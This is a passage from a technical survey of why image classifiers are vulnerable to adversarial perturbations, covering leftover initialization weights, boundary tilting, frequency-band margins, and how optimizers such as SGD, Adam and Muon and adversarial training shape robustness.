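Melamed and colleagues prove a theorem about this mechanism in two-layer ReLU networks. The training data lie in a linear subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, with ℓ dimensions orthogonal to it. The number and arrangement of the examples can be arbitrary. The network has $m$ hidden neurons, no biases, and output weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. The hidden weights start with variance $1/d$, a standard choice, and training uses the logistic loss.

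They first bound the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. Take any input $x_0$ in the subspace that activates $k$ neurons. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} .$$

This part of the gradient is a sum of the active neurons' leftover weights. These weights had no influence on training, so they are still independent random vectors, and the length of their sum is easy to estimate. If half the neurons are active and the subspace is small, the bound is about 0.5. Inputs typically have length around $\sqrt d$, so a slope of this size suggests that a perturbation much shorter than the input could change the label.

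A large gradient at one point does not prove that such a perturbation exists, since the slope may change nearby. The main theorem therefore constructs one. To attack a positive prediction, add up the leftover weights of all neurons with negative output weights, subtract those of all neurons with positive output weights, and move the input along the result. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so this movement raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive one. The perturbation $z$ that flips the decision satisfies

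$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt2\; N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $N(x_0)$ is the size of the output and $k'$ counts the active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the prediction. Melamed and colleagues argue that the output on the examples nearest the boundary can reach at most the order of $\log^2 d$ in any realistic training time, because the gradient of the logistic loss is negligible by then. The perturbation is then far shorter than the input in high dimensions.

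The constants are loose. If a quarter of the neurons count towards $k'$, the bound is about 45 times the output, which exceeds the length of a typical input when $d$ is 784. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, which allows at most three neurons at 784 dimensions and about 200 at the 150,528 dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour image. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

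Deleting the weights left over from random initialization would make the network more robust. Its output would stay the same on every input in the subspace, and perturbations orthogonal to the subspace would no longer change it. Such perturbations don't change a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction either, because they add the same amount to the squared distance from every training point. Gradient descent keeps the leftover weights because the training data provide no gradient to remove them, not because of a bias toward fragile networks.

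The direction of $z$ is the same for every input, apart from its sign, but it depends on the network's random starting weights, so two networks with independent starts will have nearly orthogonal directions. Leftover weights therefore cannot explain Szegedy and colleagues' observation that perturbations transfer between separately trained networks. The perturbations in the KKT theorems can explain this transfer because they are combinations of training inputs or cluster centres. These perturbations lie within the span of the data, so a network could have both weaknesses at once.

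### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover weights cause the fragility, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient out of the subspace is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Choosing $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$ lowers this bound to at most $1/\sqrt d$, which is small enough that the estimated perturbation is as long as the input. For $d$ = 784, these starting weights are about 40 times smaller than usual.

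Weight decay of strength λ also works, because it multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step while training on the data maintains the useful ones. With a step size of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the same 40-fold reduction takes about 74,000 steps. The guarantees for both remedies bound only the gradient at points in the subspace, not the robust radius.

Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST images projected onto their top 32 principal directions. They varied only the scale of the first layer's initial weights, then measured how large a perturbation an attack needed on 200 points from each dataset. Smaller initial weights increased the perturbation needed when the attack was unrestricted or confined to directions outside the data subspace, but had almost no effect when it was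 confined to the subspace. Since the architecture and data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the initial scale causes the extra fragility. But the projection removed all variance outside 32 directions in the MNIST images, which exaggerates the effect compared with unmodified digits.

They also drew the decision boundaries of networks trained on seven points on a line in the plane. With default settings, the boundary ran close to the line. Dividing the initial weights by 3 or adding weight decay moved it much further from the line. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

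### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) had already pointed out, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, that a boundary can separate the data well and still lie very close to them if it tilts along a direction in which they hardly vary. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) deliberately tilts the boundary of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s on MNIST. It replaces the weights $w$ with $w + ku$, where $u$ points along outer pixels that no digit uses. Accuracy on real digits stays the same for every $k$. If $w$ and $u$ are orthogonal unit vectors, $k = 10$ reduces each digit's Euclidean distance to the boundary about tenfold.

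Tanay and Griffin attribute tilting to overfitting, not to leftover starting weights. They trained linear support vector machines with different amounts of regularisation. Strong regularisation produced a classifier that was hardest to fool and close to the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an input with the average of each class. Weak regularisation let the boundary tilt to fit more training images, which made the classifier much easier to fool.

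This is compatible with the theorem that gradient descent on a linear classifier maximises the Euclidean margin, because that margin depends only on the nearest training points. A support vector machine on separable data also approaches the maximum-margin separator as its regularisation vanishes. Suppose that nearly all positive examples are at (1, 0) and one is at (−1, 0.1), and that the negative examples are the same points with their signs flipped. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a radius of 1 at almost every point but mislabels the two unusual ones. The maximum-margin separator has weights proportional to (1, 20). It labels every point correctly, but its radius is only 0.05 at each one.

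Slow learning helps robustness in this example. The second coordinate hardly varies, so gradient descent takes a long time to tilt the boundary, and stopping early leaves most points further from it. The effect of slow learning on robustness therefore depends on whether the unwanted weight comes from the random initialization or from the data.

### Weak signals in the extra dimensions

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the weakness Melamed and colleagues describe disappears at convergence. In the KKT limit, the weights are combinations of training inputs, so their component outside the data subspace is zero relative to their total length. This is correct, but the two-point example shows how low the loss must be before the limit matters, and Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still have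 an effect in practice.

Their own theorem describes a weakness that remains in the limit. They start from clustered data like those of Frei and colleagues, with intrinsic dimension $d$, and place the data in a larger space of dimension $D$. They also give each cluster a small random offset spread over all $D$ dimensions. Every example in a cluster has the same offset, so the offset carries information about the label, and the converged weights contain a combination of these offsets. The perturbation needed in the extra dimensions shrinks as the gap $D-d$ grows, and its sup norm tends to zero. A smaller initialization would not help, because the network learns this part of its weights from the data.

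Real images are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Even with two clusters, the conditions require an intrinsic dimension of at least about 60,000, assuming an unstated constant is 1. Haldar and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension at 13 to 38 for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, depending on the method. A low intrinsic dimension also does not imply that some components of the weights stay fixed during training. For example, a one-dimensional curve can bend through every direction of the input space, and gradient descent can then change every component of the weights.

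Haldar and colleagues infer that unnecessarily high resolution makes networks more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin had earlier found no such effect in a linear classifier. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28-by-28 to 200-by-200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both versions. The Euclidean size of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, so the perturbation was about equally visible at both resolutions. Their enlarged digits had no class-specific offsets in the new dimensions, which may explain why their result differs from Haldar and colleagues' inference.

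### Margins measured direction by direction

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured input margins in chosen directions by restricting the DeepFool attack to a subspace and recording the length of the smallest perturbation it found there. Like any attack, DeepFool can overstate the true margins.

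In their first test, only one of 100 directions carries information about the label. The other 99 contain Gaussian noise with variance 1. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples, without weight decay, and compared it with logistic regression. The table gives median Euclidean margins over 1,000 points.

| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
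| The informative direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three noise directions | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The margin along the noise directions is therefore about five times as large as the margin along the informative one. It would be infinite if the network ignored the noise completely. It is finite partly because noise and labels correlate by chance in a finite sample, which affects even a linear classifier that starts at zero. If the network is roughly linear nearby, combining the two median margins gives 2.45, only 2% less than the margin along the informative direction alone.

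These results are consistent with the subspace theorem, which concerns directions with no variance. A random starting weight along such a direction causes no errors in training. The noise directions here have high variance, so the same weight causes errors and gradient descent removes it quickly.

### The overlap on natural images

The two lines of evidence overlap on natural images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform to divide images into frequency bands. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies, where these images have little energy. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies.

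To check whether the data caused this pattern, they swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The small margins moved to the high frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet, so the pattern depends heavily on the data. The new margins did not exactly mirror the original ones, which *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) takes as a sign that architecture also matters.

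The closest match to the subspace theorem is a low-pass version of CIFAR-10, which keeps only a 16-by-16 block of the 32-by-32 frequencies. The training images have no energy in the removed bands. If leftover weights dominated, a network trained on these images should have small margins in those bands. Instead, 95% of test images had a margin above 5.05 in the highest band tested. The network was also 89.7% accurate on the original images, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the originals.

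Weight decay is a likely explanation. These networks were trained for 50 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Under the reported settings, a weight component that received no gradient from the data would shrink to less than 0.01% of its starting size. The networks were also convolutional. A small filter acts only on patches of an image, and patches of a low-pass image still vary in every direction, so gradient descent can change all of the filter's components.

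Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also took a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which had boundaries at high frequencies, and continued training it on the low-pass images. The high-frequency boundaries disappeared after a few epochs at a low learning rate. This gave weight decay little time to act, so convolution may matter more than weight decay.

These measurements are evidence against leftover weights being the main cause of fragility in ordinary image networks, because the networks' smallest margins are along directions they use to classify. Leftover weights could still contribute, since each search covered only a small block of frequencies, and weights spread thinly over many directions are much easier to exploit together. On ImageNet, a 16-by-16 block contains 1/196 of the frequencies, so if the weights were spread evenly, a search over all frequencies would find a margin 14 times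 smaller than a search over one block.

A large margin also does not prove that a direction lacks useful information. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits have large margins at high frequencies. But when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from the digits, a ResNet18 trained on what remained reached 98.7% accuracy. The networks trained on ordinary digits had left unused a feature that was nearly sufficient for classification, as networks do in the planted-feature experiments.

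### A weak linear feature against a strong nonlinear one

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether a network still chooses a linear feature when its margin is very small, which the theory of simplicity bias leaves open. Their 100-dimensional data contain a linear feature with values ±ε and a nonlinear one in which the classes alternate every 10 units. The nonlinear feature allows a margin of 5.

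For ε below 0.2, the network used the nonlinear feature and almost ignored the linear one. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to separating the classes with the linear feature alone. Just after the switch, the network's margin was therefore about a tenth of what the nonlinear feature allowed. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds did not change the result.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours decision regions in which straight paths connect examples of the same class, and that such regions become easy to find only when ε is large enough. Another possible explanation is that the network learns the linear feature too slowly. That feature has variance $\epsilon^2$, which is 0.04 at ε = 0.2 and 0.25 at ε = 0.5, so the network may fit the data with the nonlinear feature first. In either case, the network prefers linear features except the weakest ones, and some of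 those it uses make it much less robust.

### How architecture changes the effective variance

How quickly a deep network learns a direction depends on more than the variance of the raw data. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on 32-by-32 images in which a single Fourier wave separates the classes and noise fills every other direction. They varied the wave's frequency while keeping the strengths of the signal and noise fixed. Test accuracy varied greatly with the frequency, even for networks that fitted nearly all the training data. At many frequencies, logistic regression did better than DenseNet. Removing the pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, made accuracy much more even across frequencies.

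They explain the effect with a linear model of pooling. If the pooling filter passes a frequency with strength $m$, the signal's contribution to the curvature of the loss is proportional to $\epsilon^2 m^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the signal. A frequency that the filter weakens tenfold therefore contributes as little as an unweakened frequency with a hundredth of the variance. The model predicts slow learning even when pooling destroys no information, and in the experiments with little noise, some frequencies did take much longer to learn than others.

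These experiments measure accuracy and training time, not input margins, so they do not establish how much pooling affects robustness. They do suggest that swapping the frequencies did not exactly mirror the margins because the swap changed the data's variance at each frequency but not the architecture's biases.

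## Experiments that change the optimizer

If gradient descent selects a fragile network from all those that fit the data, a different optimizer might select a more robust one from the same data and architecture. Faghri and colleagues found this for linear classifiers, where each optimizer gave the best protection against attacks in one norm. For deep networks, in theory, each optimizer also tends to keep a certain norm of the weights small, but that norm no longer determines which attacks the network resists. On image data, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, produces somewhat more robust networks than Adam, another widely used optimizer. The difference is small compared with the effect of adversarial training.

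### Steepest descent in nonlinear networks

*Flavors of Margin* extends Lyu and Li's theorem on homogeneous networks to steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps. The optimizer's norm replaces the Euclidean one both in the parameter margin and in the problem whose KKT points training approaches. By comparing how fast the numerator and denominator grow, the proof shows that the smoothed margin, $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^L$, still never decreases once $\mathcal L$ is below 1, where $\mathcal L$ is the total exponential loss and $L$ is the network's degree of homogeneity.

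1. Steepest descent moves at a speed equal to the dual norm of the gradient, so the loss falls at rate $s^2$.
2. Because the network is homogeneous, $-\theta\cdot\nabla\mathcal L$ is at least $L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$. By the definition of the dual norm, it is also at most $\|\theta\|s$.
3. The numerator's relative growth rate is $s^2/(\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L))$, which by step 2 is at least $Ls/\|\theta\|$. The denominator's relative growth rate is at most $Ls/\|\theta\|$, so the fraction cannot fall.

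The theorem now covers sign descent and coordinate descent, which an earlier version excluded because it required the square of the norm to be smooth.

The researchers tested this on two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate a sparse "teacher" network. After each network fitted the training data, gradient, sign and coordinate descent each increased the margin in their own norm. Some runs used gradient descent until training accuracy was perfect, then switched to one of the other two. The switch hardly changed test accuracy, while using coordinate descent from the start gave much higher accuracy. Switching also did not reliably produce the expected margins, since runs that switched to coordinate descent ended with a smaller margin in coordinate descent's norm than runs that kept gradient descent throughout. Much of an optimizer's effect can therefore come from early training, which the theorem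 does not cover. These experiments measured accuracy on new inputs, not robust radii, so a late switch may matter more for robustness.

### Adam and its small constant

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$, the average of recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. Each step is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\kappa},$$

where κ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient for a weight holds steady at $g$, the step has size $\eta|g|/(|g|+\kappa)$. For $g=0.001$ this is almost exactly η, and it would be the same for a gradient ten times as large, so Adam behaves like sign descent. For $g=10^{-10}$ the step is about $0.01\eta$ and is nearly proportional to $g$, so Adam behaves like gradient descent.

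Two theorems about Adam seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about κ, the small constant added to the denominator of Adam's update. Wang and co-authors proved in 2021 that on homogeneous networks Adam shares gradient descent's bias towards a large margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam on a linear classifier maximises the margin relative to the sup norm, as sign descent does. Wang and co-authors assumed a positive κ. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero and eventually fall far below any positive κ, so Adam ends up with gradient descent's bias. Zhang and colleagues set κ to zero, so Adam keeps the bias of sign descent.

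Practical training usually stops long before the gradients are that small. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 random points in 50 dimensions for a million steps, and Adam approached the sup-norm solution whether κ was zero or $10^{-8}$. They chose the dataset, out of ten candidates, on which the sup-norm and Euclidean solutions differed most. In *Flavors of Margin*, two-layer networks trained with Adam on pairs of MNIST digits first followed sign descent and increased the sup-norm margin. That margin fell and the Euclidean margin started to grow only when the loss was below $10^{-7}$. Larger values of κ made this second stage start more slowly but then progress faster, so the switch is more complicated than the one-weight calculation suggests.

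Adam also converges faster than gradient descent in this theory. If the step size shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$, Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between Adam's sup-norm margin and the best possible one by a multiple of $t^{-1/4}$, whereas the gap for gradient descent shrinks only logarithmically. In practice, a run of Adam may therefore get closer to its limit than a run of gradient descent gets to its own.

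Adam's implicit bias also depends on batch size. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier if it uses one example per step. For example, if every input coordinate is +1 or −1, the gradient on a single example has the same magnitude in every coordinate, so $v$ is the same for all weights and Adam rescales their updates equally, as gradient descent would. With the full dataset, gradients from different examples partly cancel, by different amounts in different coordinates, and Adam's rescaling removes the resulting differences in magnitude. Baek and colleagues report that sign descent with momentum keeps its sup-norm bias at any batch size.

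### Muon and spectral descent

The optimizers Muon and Shampoo treat the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a positive number called a singular value. Muon replaces the singular values of the averaged gradient with values close to 1, so every pattern in the gradient gets a step of nearly the same size. If the new values are exactly 1 and there is no momentum, Muon is steepest descent in the *spectral norm*, the largest singular value, which measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector. Shampoo is also steepest descent in this norm if it does not accumulate past gradients. In a two-layer MNIST experiment in *Flavors of Margin*, Shampoo reached a larger spectral margin than gradient descent or Adam.

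Fan and co-authors proved in 2025 that this idealised Muon maximises the spectral margin on linearly separable data. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) shows that ordinary implementations do not. They approximate the singular-value replacement by applying a polynomial a fixed number of times (Newton–Schulz iteration) and use a small stabilising constant. With these choices, the weights stay within a bounded distance of those of gradient descent and converge to the direction with the largest margin relative to the *Frobenius norm*, the Euclidean length of the matrix entries treated as one vector. Some settings lead to a direction that maximises neither margin.

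The cause is probably much the same as with Adam. Once the gradient is tiny compared with the constant, a fixed number of iterations can only multiply the gradient's singular values by a fixed factor, so the step stays proportional to the gradient. Wu and colleagues prove that the spectral bias returns if the number of iterations grows logarithmically during training.

For a linear classifier with several classes, the distance to the boundary between classes $y$ and $j$ depends on the difference between two rows of the weight matrix, $w_y-w_j$. The Euclidean length of this difference is at most $\sqrt2$ times the matrix's spectral norm, so a large spectral margin guarantees some robustness to Euclidean attacks. The Frobenius norm gives a similar but weaker guarantee. For example, if the matrix has ten perpendicular rows of length 1, its spectral norm is 1, and the bound equals the exact length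 of each difference. Its Frobenius norm is about 3.16, so the same bound with that norm is 3.16 times too large. With two classes and one row of weights, the two norms are equal, and Muon has no advantage over gradient descent.

| Optimizer | Norm of the weights it keeps small | Attack this resists in a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Coordinate descent | l1 | Sup norm |
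| Sign descent | Sup norm | l1 |
| Full-batch Adam, gradients well above κ | Sup norm | l1 |
| Full-batch Adam, gradients well below κ | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Muon, exact | Spectral | Euclidean |
| Muon, usual implementation | Frobenius | Euclidean |

SGD should usually be more robust than Adam to sup-norm attacks, though neither is the best choice against them. On a two-point dataset $x$ and $-x$, gradient descent's sup-norm radius is $\|x\|_2^2/\|x\|_1$ and sign descent's is $\|x\|_1/d$, which is never larger. If $x$ has many standard normal coordinates, these radii are about 1.25 and 0.80 respectively, and sign descent's Euclidean radius is about 80% of gradient descent's. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes another constructed problem in which the SGD solution is more robust than the adaptive one to both sup-norm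 and Euclidean attacks.

### Why the norms no longer match in deep networks

In a linear classifier, the weight vector is also the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so limiting a norm of the weights limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the output.

This link fails in networks with a hidden layer, because the parameter margin can change while the network's function stays the same. Suppose each neuron in a two-layer ReLU network is replaced by four copies, with all incoming and outgoing weights halved. Each copy contributes a quarter of the original neuron's output, so the network computes the same function and has the same robust radius at every input. The sum of squared weights is also unchanged. But the largest weight halves, so the sup-norm parameter margin becomes four times as large, and the l1 norm of the weights doubles, so the l1 parameter margin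 falls to a quarter of its value. Sign descent can therefore improve its margin by spreading a function over more neurons, and coordinate descent by using fewer, without making the network more robust.

Even the Euclidean norm does not correspond to one fixed norm in input space, because the architecture of a linear network determines which norm of the effective classifier gradient descent keeps small. A nonlinear network has no single effective classifier, since different neurons are active at different inputs.

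A general inequality connects the two kinds of norm, but only loosely. If a network alternates weight matrices with ReLU units, a Euclidean perturbation of size ε changes its output by at most ε times the product of the layers' spectral norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Muon. It proves that, under weight decay λ, each layer's spectral norm stays below the larger of its starting value and about $1/\lambda$. The paper uses λ = 0.0005, which gives a limit of 2,000 per layer. For a plain 18-layer network, the product of these limits is more than $10^{59}$, so the guarantee has no practical use. For sup-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 images, it is weaker by another factor of about 55, the square root of the number of input values. The paper presents the limit as a way to understand Muon's stability, not as a tight guarantee of robustness.

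### SGD, Adam and RMSProp on image data

The effect on deep networks therefore has to be measured. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) made the most extensive comparison under standard training in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. They compared SGD with Adam and RMSProp, which scales steps as Adam does but uses the current gradient in place of $m$. The seven datasets include Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), Caltech101 (objects in 101 classes) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). They trained small convolutional networks on the two MNIST-style datasets and PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet18, on the rest.

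Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for SGD, Adam and RMSProp, in that order, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | No attack | Euclidean attack (size) | Sup-norm attack (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 / 98.9 | 66.3 / 54.7 / 50.0 (1.0) | 31.5 / 8.8 / 7.3 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 24.3 / 6.0 / 15.9 (0.5) | 22.3 / 5.3 / 16.3 (0.03) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | 37.6 / 29.6 / 25.5 (0.2) | 21.3 / 13.9 / 14.0 (2/255) |
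| CIFAR-100 | 59.8 / 61.1 / 60.4 | 12.9 / 7.1 / 10.5 (0.2) | 5.6 / 2.5 / 3.5 (2/255) |
| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 63.6 / 57.8 / 57.9 (0.2) | 49.8 / 47.5 / 46.3 (2/255) |
| Caltech101 | 70.8 / 72.3 / 73.8 | 47.0 / 44.5 / 11.3 (1.0) | 27.9 / 22.0 / 1.9 (2/255) |
| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 31.5 / 30.3 (1.0) | 14.3 / 6.2 / 6.2 (2/255) |

SGD ranks first in every table entry that measures performance under attack. Ma and colleagues also tested other perturbation sizes and Gaussian noise, and SGD lost or tied in a few of those tests, all at the mildest setting.

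These differences in accuracy correspond to fairly small differences in perturbation size. If we interpolate between the sizes Ma and colleagues tested, the Adam network on CIFAR-10 falls to SGD's 21.3% accuracy at about 1.8/255 instead of 2/255. Across the sup-norm column, the perturbation that brings Adam down to SGD's accuracy is 4% to 23% smaller than the one used on SGD. RMSProp on Caltech101 is an outlier, since a perturbation half as large already lowers its accuracy more than the full-size one lowers SGD's.

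The comparison is fair in several ways. Ma and colleagues searched a wide range of learning rates for each optimizer and kept the rate with the best validation accuracy. Without an attack, the optimizers' accuracies differ by at most 1.4 percentage points on every dataset except Caltech101, where SGD is up to three points behind. The attacks, which come from Croce and Hein's 2020 ensemble and need no manual tuning, were strong enough to break these networks, since accuracy on the 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images falls below 1% at 4/255. Most attacked accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth of a point, which is consistent with three runs on 1,000 images each. At that sample size, gaps of a point or two could be sampling error, but the larger gaps are well beyond it.

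The design also has weaknesses. Ma and colleagues chose the learning rate by ordinary accuracy, so their results show how robust a typical user's network would be, but not how robust each optimizer could be at equal accuracy. They trained every network for 200 epochs, regardless of how closely it had fitted the data by then. They used no weight decay, which would have shrunk weights not needed to fit the data. They also did not test l1 attacks, the one kind that Adam's sup-norm bias should resist, so we cannot tell from the results whether each optimizer best resists a different kind of attack or SGD is more robust overall.

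Two further experiments suggest that the limiting norm is not the main influence. Momentum does not change gradient descent's limit on linear classifiers, but adding it to SGD on Imagenette raised accuracy against perturbations of sup-norm size 1/255 from 47.2% to 56.4%. That difference is larger than the one between plain SGD and Adam, which scored 39.4%. On Caltech101, momentum lowered accuracy at the same perturbation size from 48.3% to 44.2%. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch, cut the SGD network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 21.3% to 9.1%, below that of Adam without batch normalisation. SGD was still more robust than Adam when both used it.

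The difference also appeared outside these networks, though not always clearly. On Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken words, training with SGD gave 70.0% accuracy under a Euclidean attack, and Adam gave 60.7%. When only the final part of a pretrained vision transformer was fine-tuned on Imagenette, accuracy under an attack of size 1/255 was 1.3% with SGD and 0.7% with Adam, both too close to zero to be informative.

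Sign descent is missing from the deep-network comparison because it trains deep networks poorly. In 2026, Yan and colleagues described Muon's effect on adversarial robustness as unexplored, and their own comparison of optimizers uses adversarial training.

### Frequencies that the label does not need

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to image frequencies that a network does not need. They trained new networks on images with more than half of the frequency components removed, either the weakest or the highest, and accuracy on the original test images barely changed. Standard training therefore barely constrains how a network responds to these components, so networks trained with different optimizers can respond to them differently.

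To test this, they divided the frequencies into ten equal bands and added Gaussian noise to the test images in one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by similar amounts for all three optimizers. As the frequency of the noise increased, its effect on SGD networks quickly vanished, while Adam and RMSProp networks remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, they were especially vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper bands.

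A three-pixel example shows how an adaptive optimizer can create such a sensitivity. Suppose no training image contains any of the pattern (1, −2, 1), the fastest-changing of the three cosine waves that make up a three-pixel image. The gradient for a linear model's weights then contains none of it either. If the gradient is (3, 1, −1), for example, gradient descent leaves the weight along the pattern at its starting value. Sign descent replaces the gradient with its signs, (1, 1, −1), whose product with (1, −2, 1) is −2, so the step changes the weight along a pattern that never occurs in the data. This change does not affect the training loss, so training does not correct it. The effect is substantial in larger models. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, about 36% of the squared length of a sign-descent step is perpendicular to the gradient.

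Ma and colleagues analyse this three-pixel case for least-squares regression. The unwanted weight grows until the weight on the lowest frequency reaches its target and starts to oscillate around it. In their simulation, sign descent's worst-case error under a Euclidean attack was 1.146 times gradient descent's. This error is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, so sign descent's vector was only 7% longer.

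The account fits the results for random noise better than those for attacks. On Imagenette, accuracy under Gaussian noise with variance 0.05 was 67.2% for SGD and 29.1% for Adam, a gap of 38 points. The gap was at most 14 points under every attack in the comparison on that dataset. Random noise reaches every frequency, but an attacker can choose the directions in which the network is weakest. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that these were mostly low frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet, and the three optimizers give similar sensitivity at low frequencies. High frequencies are also not strictly irrelevant, since networks can classify MNIST digits well from them alone.

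Ma and colleagues offer further evidence from the product of the layers' norms, which limits how quickly a network's output can change with its input. The product was smallest for SGD on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 26.8, against 28.7 for Adam and 37.8 for RMSProp. But the distance to the boundary depends on the size of the output as well as its rate of change. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the product without changing any decision, so a larger product might only mean larger outputs. Differences in the product also match differences in robustness poorly. On CIFAR-100, the products for SGD and Adam differ by 4%, while average top-5 accuracy under noise and attacks differs by ten points.

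### Comparison with adversarial training

Yan and colleagues adversarially trained a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, using sup-norm perturbations of size 8/255. The network kept 45.8% accuracy against sup-norm attacks of that size and 58.2% against Euclidean attacks of size 0.5. The table gives the perturbation sizes at which each network's accuracy falls to those levels. The values for standard training are interpolated from Ma and colleagues' results.

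| Training | Accuracy without attack | Sup-norm size for 45.8% | Euclidean size for 58.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, RMSProp | 90.5% | 1.06/255 | 0.105 |
| Standard, Adam | 90.7% | 1.13/255 | 0.117 |
| Standard, SGD | 90.2% | 1.25/255 | 0.131 |
| Adversarial, SGD | 78.6% | 8/255 | 0.5 |

Using SGD instead of Adam increases the tolerated perturbation by about 11% in both the sup norm and the Euclidean norm, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training increases it by a factor of about six in the sup norm and four in the Euclidean norm, but lowers ordinary accuracy by about 12 points. The two studies differ in training details, and Yan and colleagues used a ten-step attack by default, which may overstate robust accuracy. They also selected the training checkpoint for its sup-norm robustness; the final checkpoint scored 41.7%. None of these differences is likely to explain a sixfold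 gap.

The small gap between optimizers does not rule out implicit bias as the main cause of fragility. SGD, Adam and RMSProp all follow gradients of the same loss and may share a bias toward simple or averaged features, which comparing them cannot detect. The comparison does show that replacing SGD's bias with Adam's is not enough to make a network robust. Under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255 in sup norm, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the standard SGD network labels 0.9% of images correctly and the Adam network 0.2%.

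## What adversarial training converges to

Adversarial training improves robustness far more than switching between SGD and Adam, but it still uses gradient descent and so has an implicit bias. At each step it perturbs every training input to raise the loss as much as the budget permits, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed inputs. For linear classifiers, researchers have proved which separator this process approaches. That separator resists the training attack at every training point, but the optimizer influences which such separator training finds.

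### The robust loss of a linear classifier

As before, let $x_n$ be the $n$-th training input multiplied by its label, so that $w\cdot x_n$ is the signed output. A perturbation of size ε can lower this output by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. The loss rises as the signed output falls, so the worst perturbation achieves the full reduction. The exponential loss becomes

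$$\sum_n e^{-(w\cdot x_n-\varepsilon\|w\|_*)}.$$

Let γ be the largest robust radius that any linear classifier achieves on the training set. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that ε can be too large for implicit bias to matter. If ε exceeds γ, every linear classifier misclassifies some perturbed example, so scaling up the weights eventually raises the adversarial loss. That loss then has a single finite minimiser, which also minimises the standard loss plus a penalty on the dual norm of the weights.

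If ε is below γ, many separators can bring the loss to zero as their weights grow. Gradient descent then approaches the direction of the solution to

$$\min_w \|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_n-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\ge 1 \ \text{for every } n.$$

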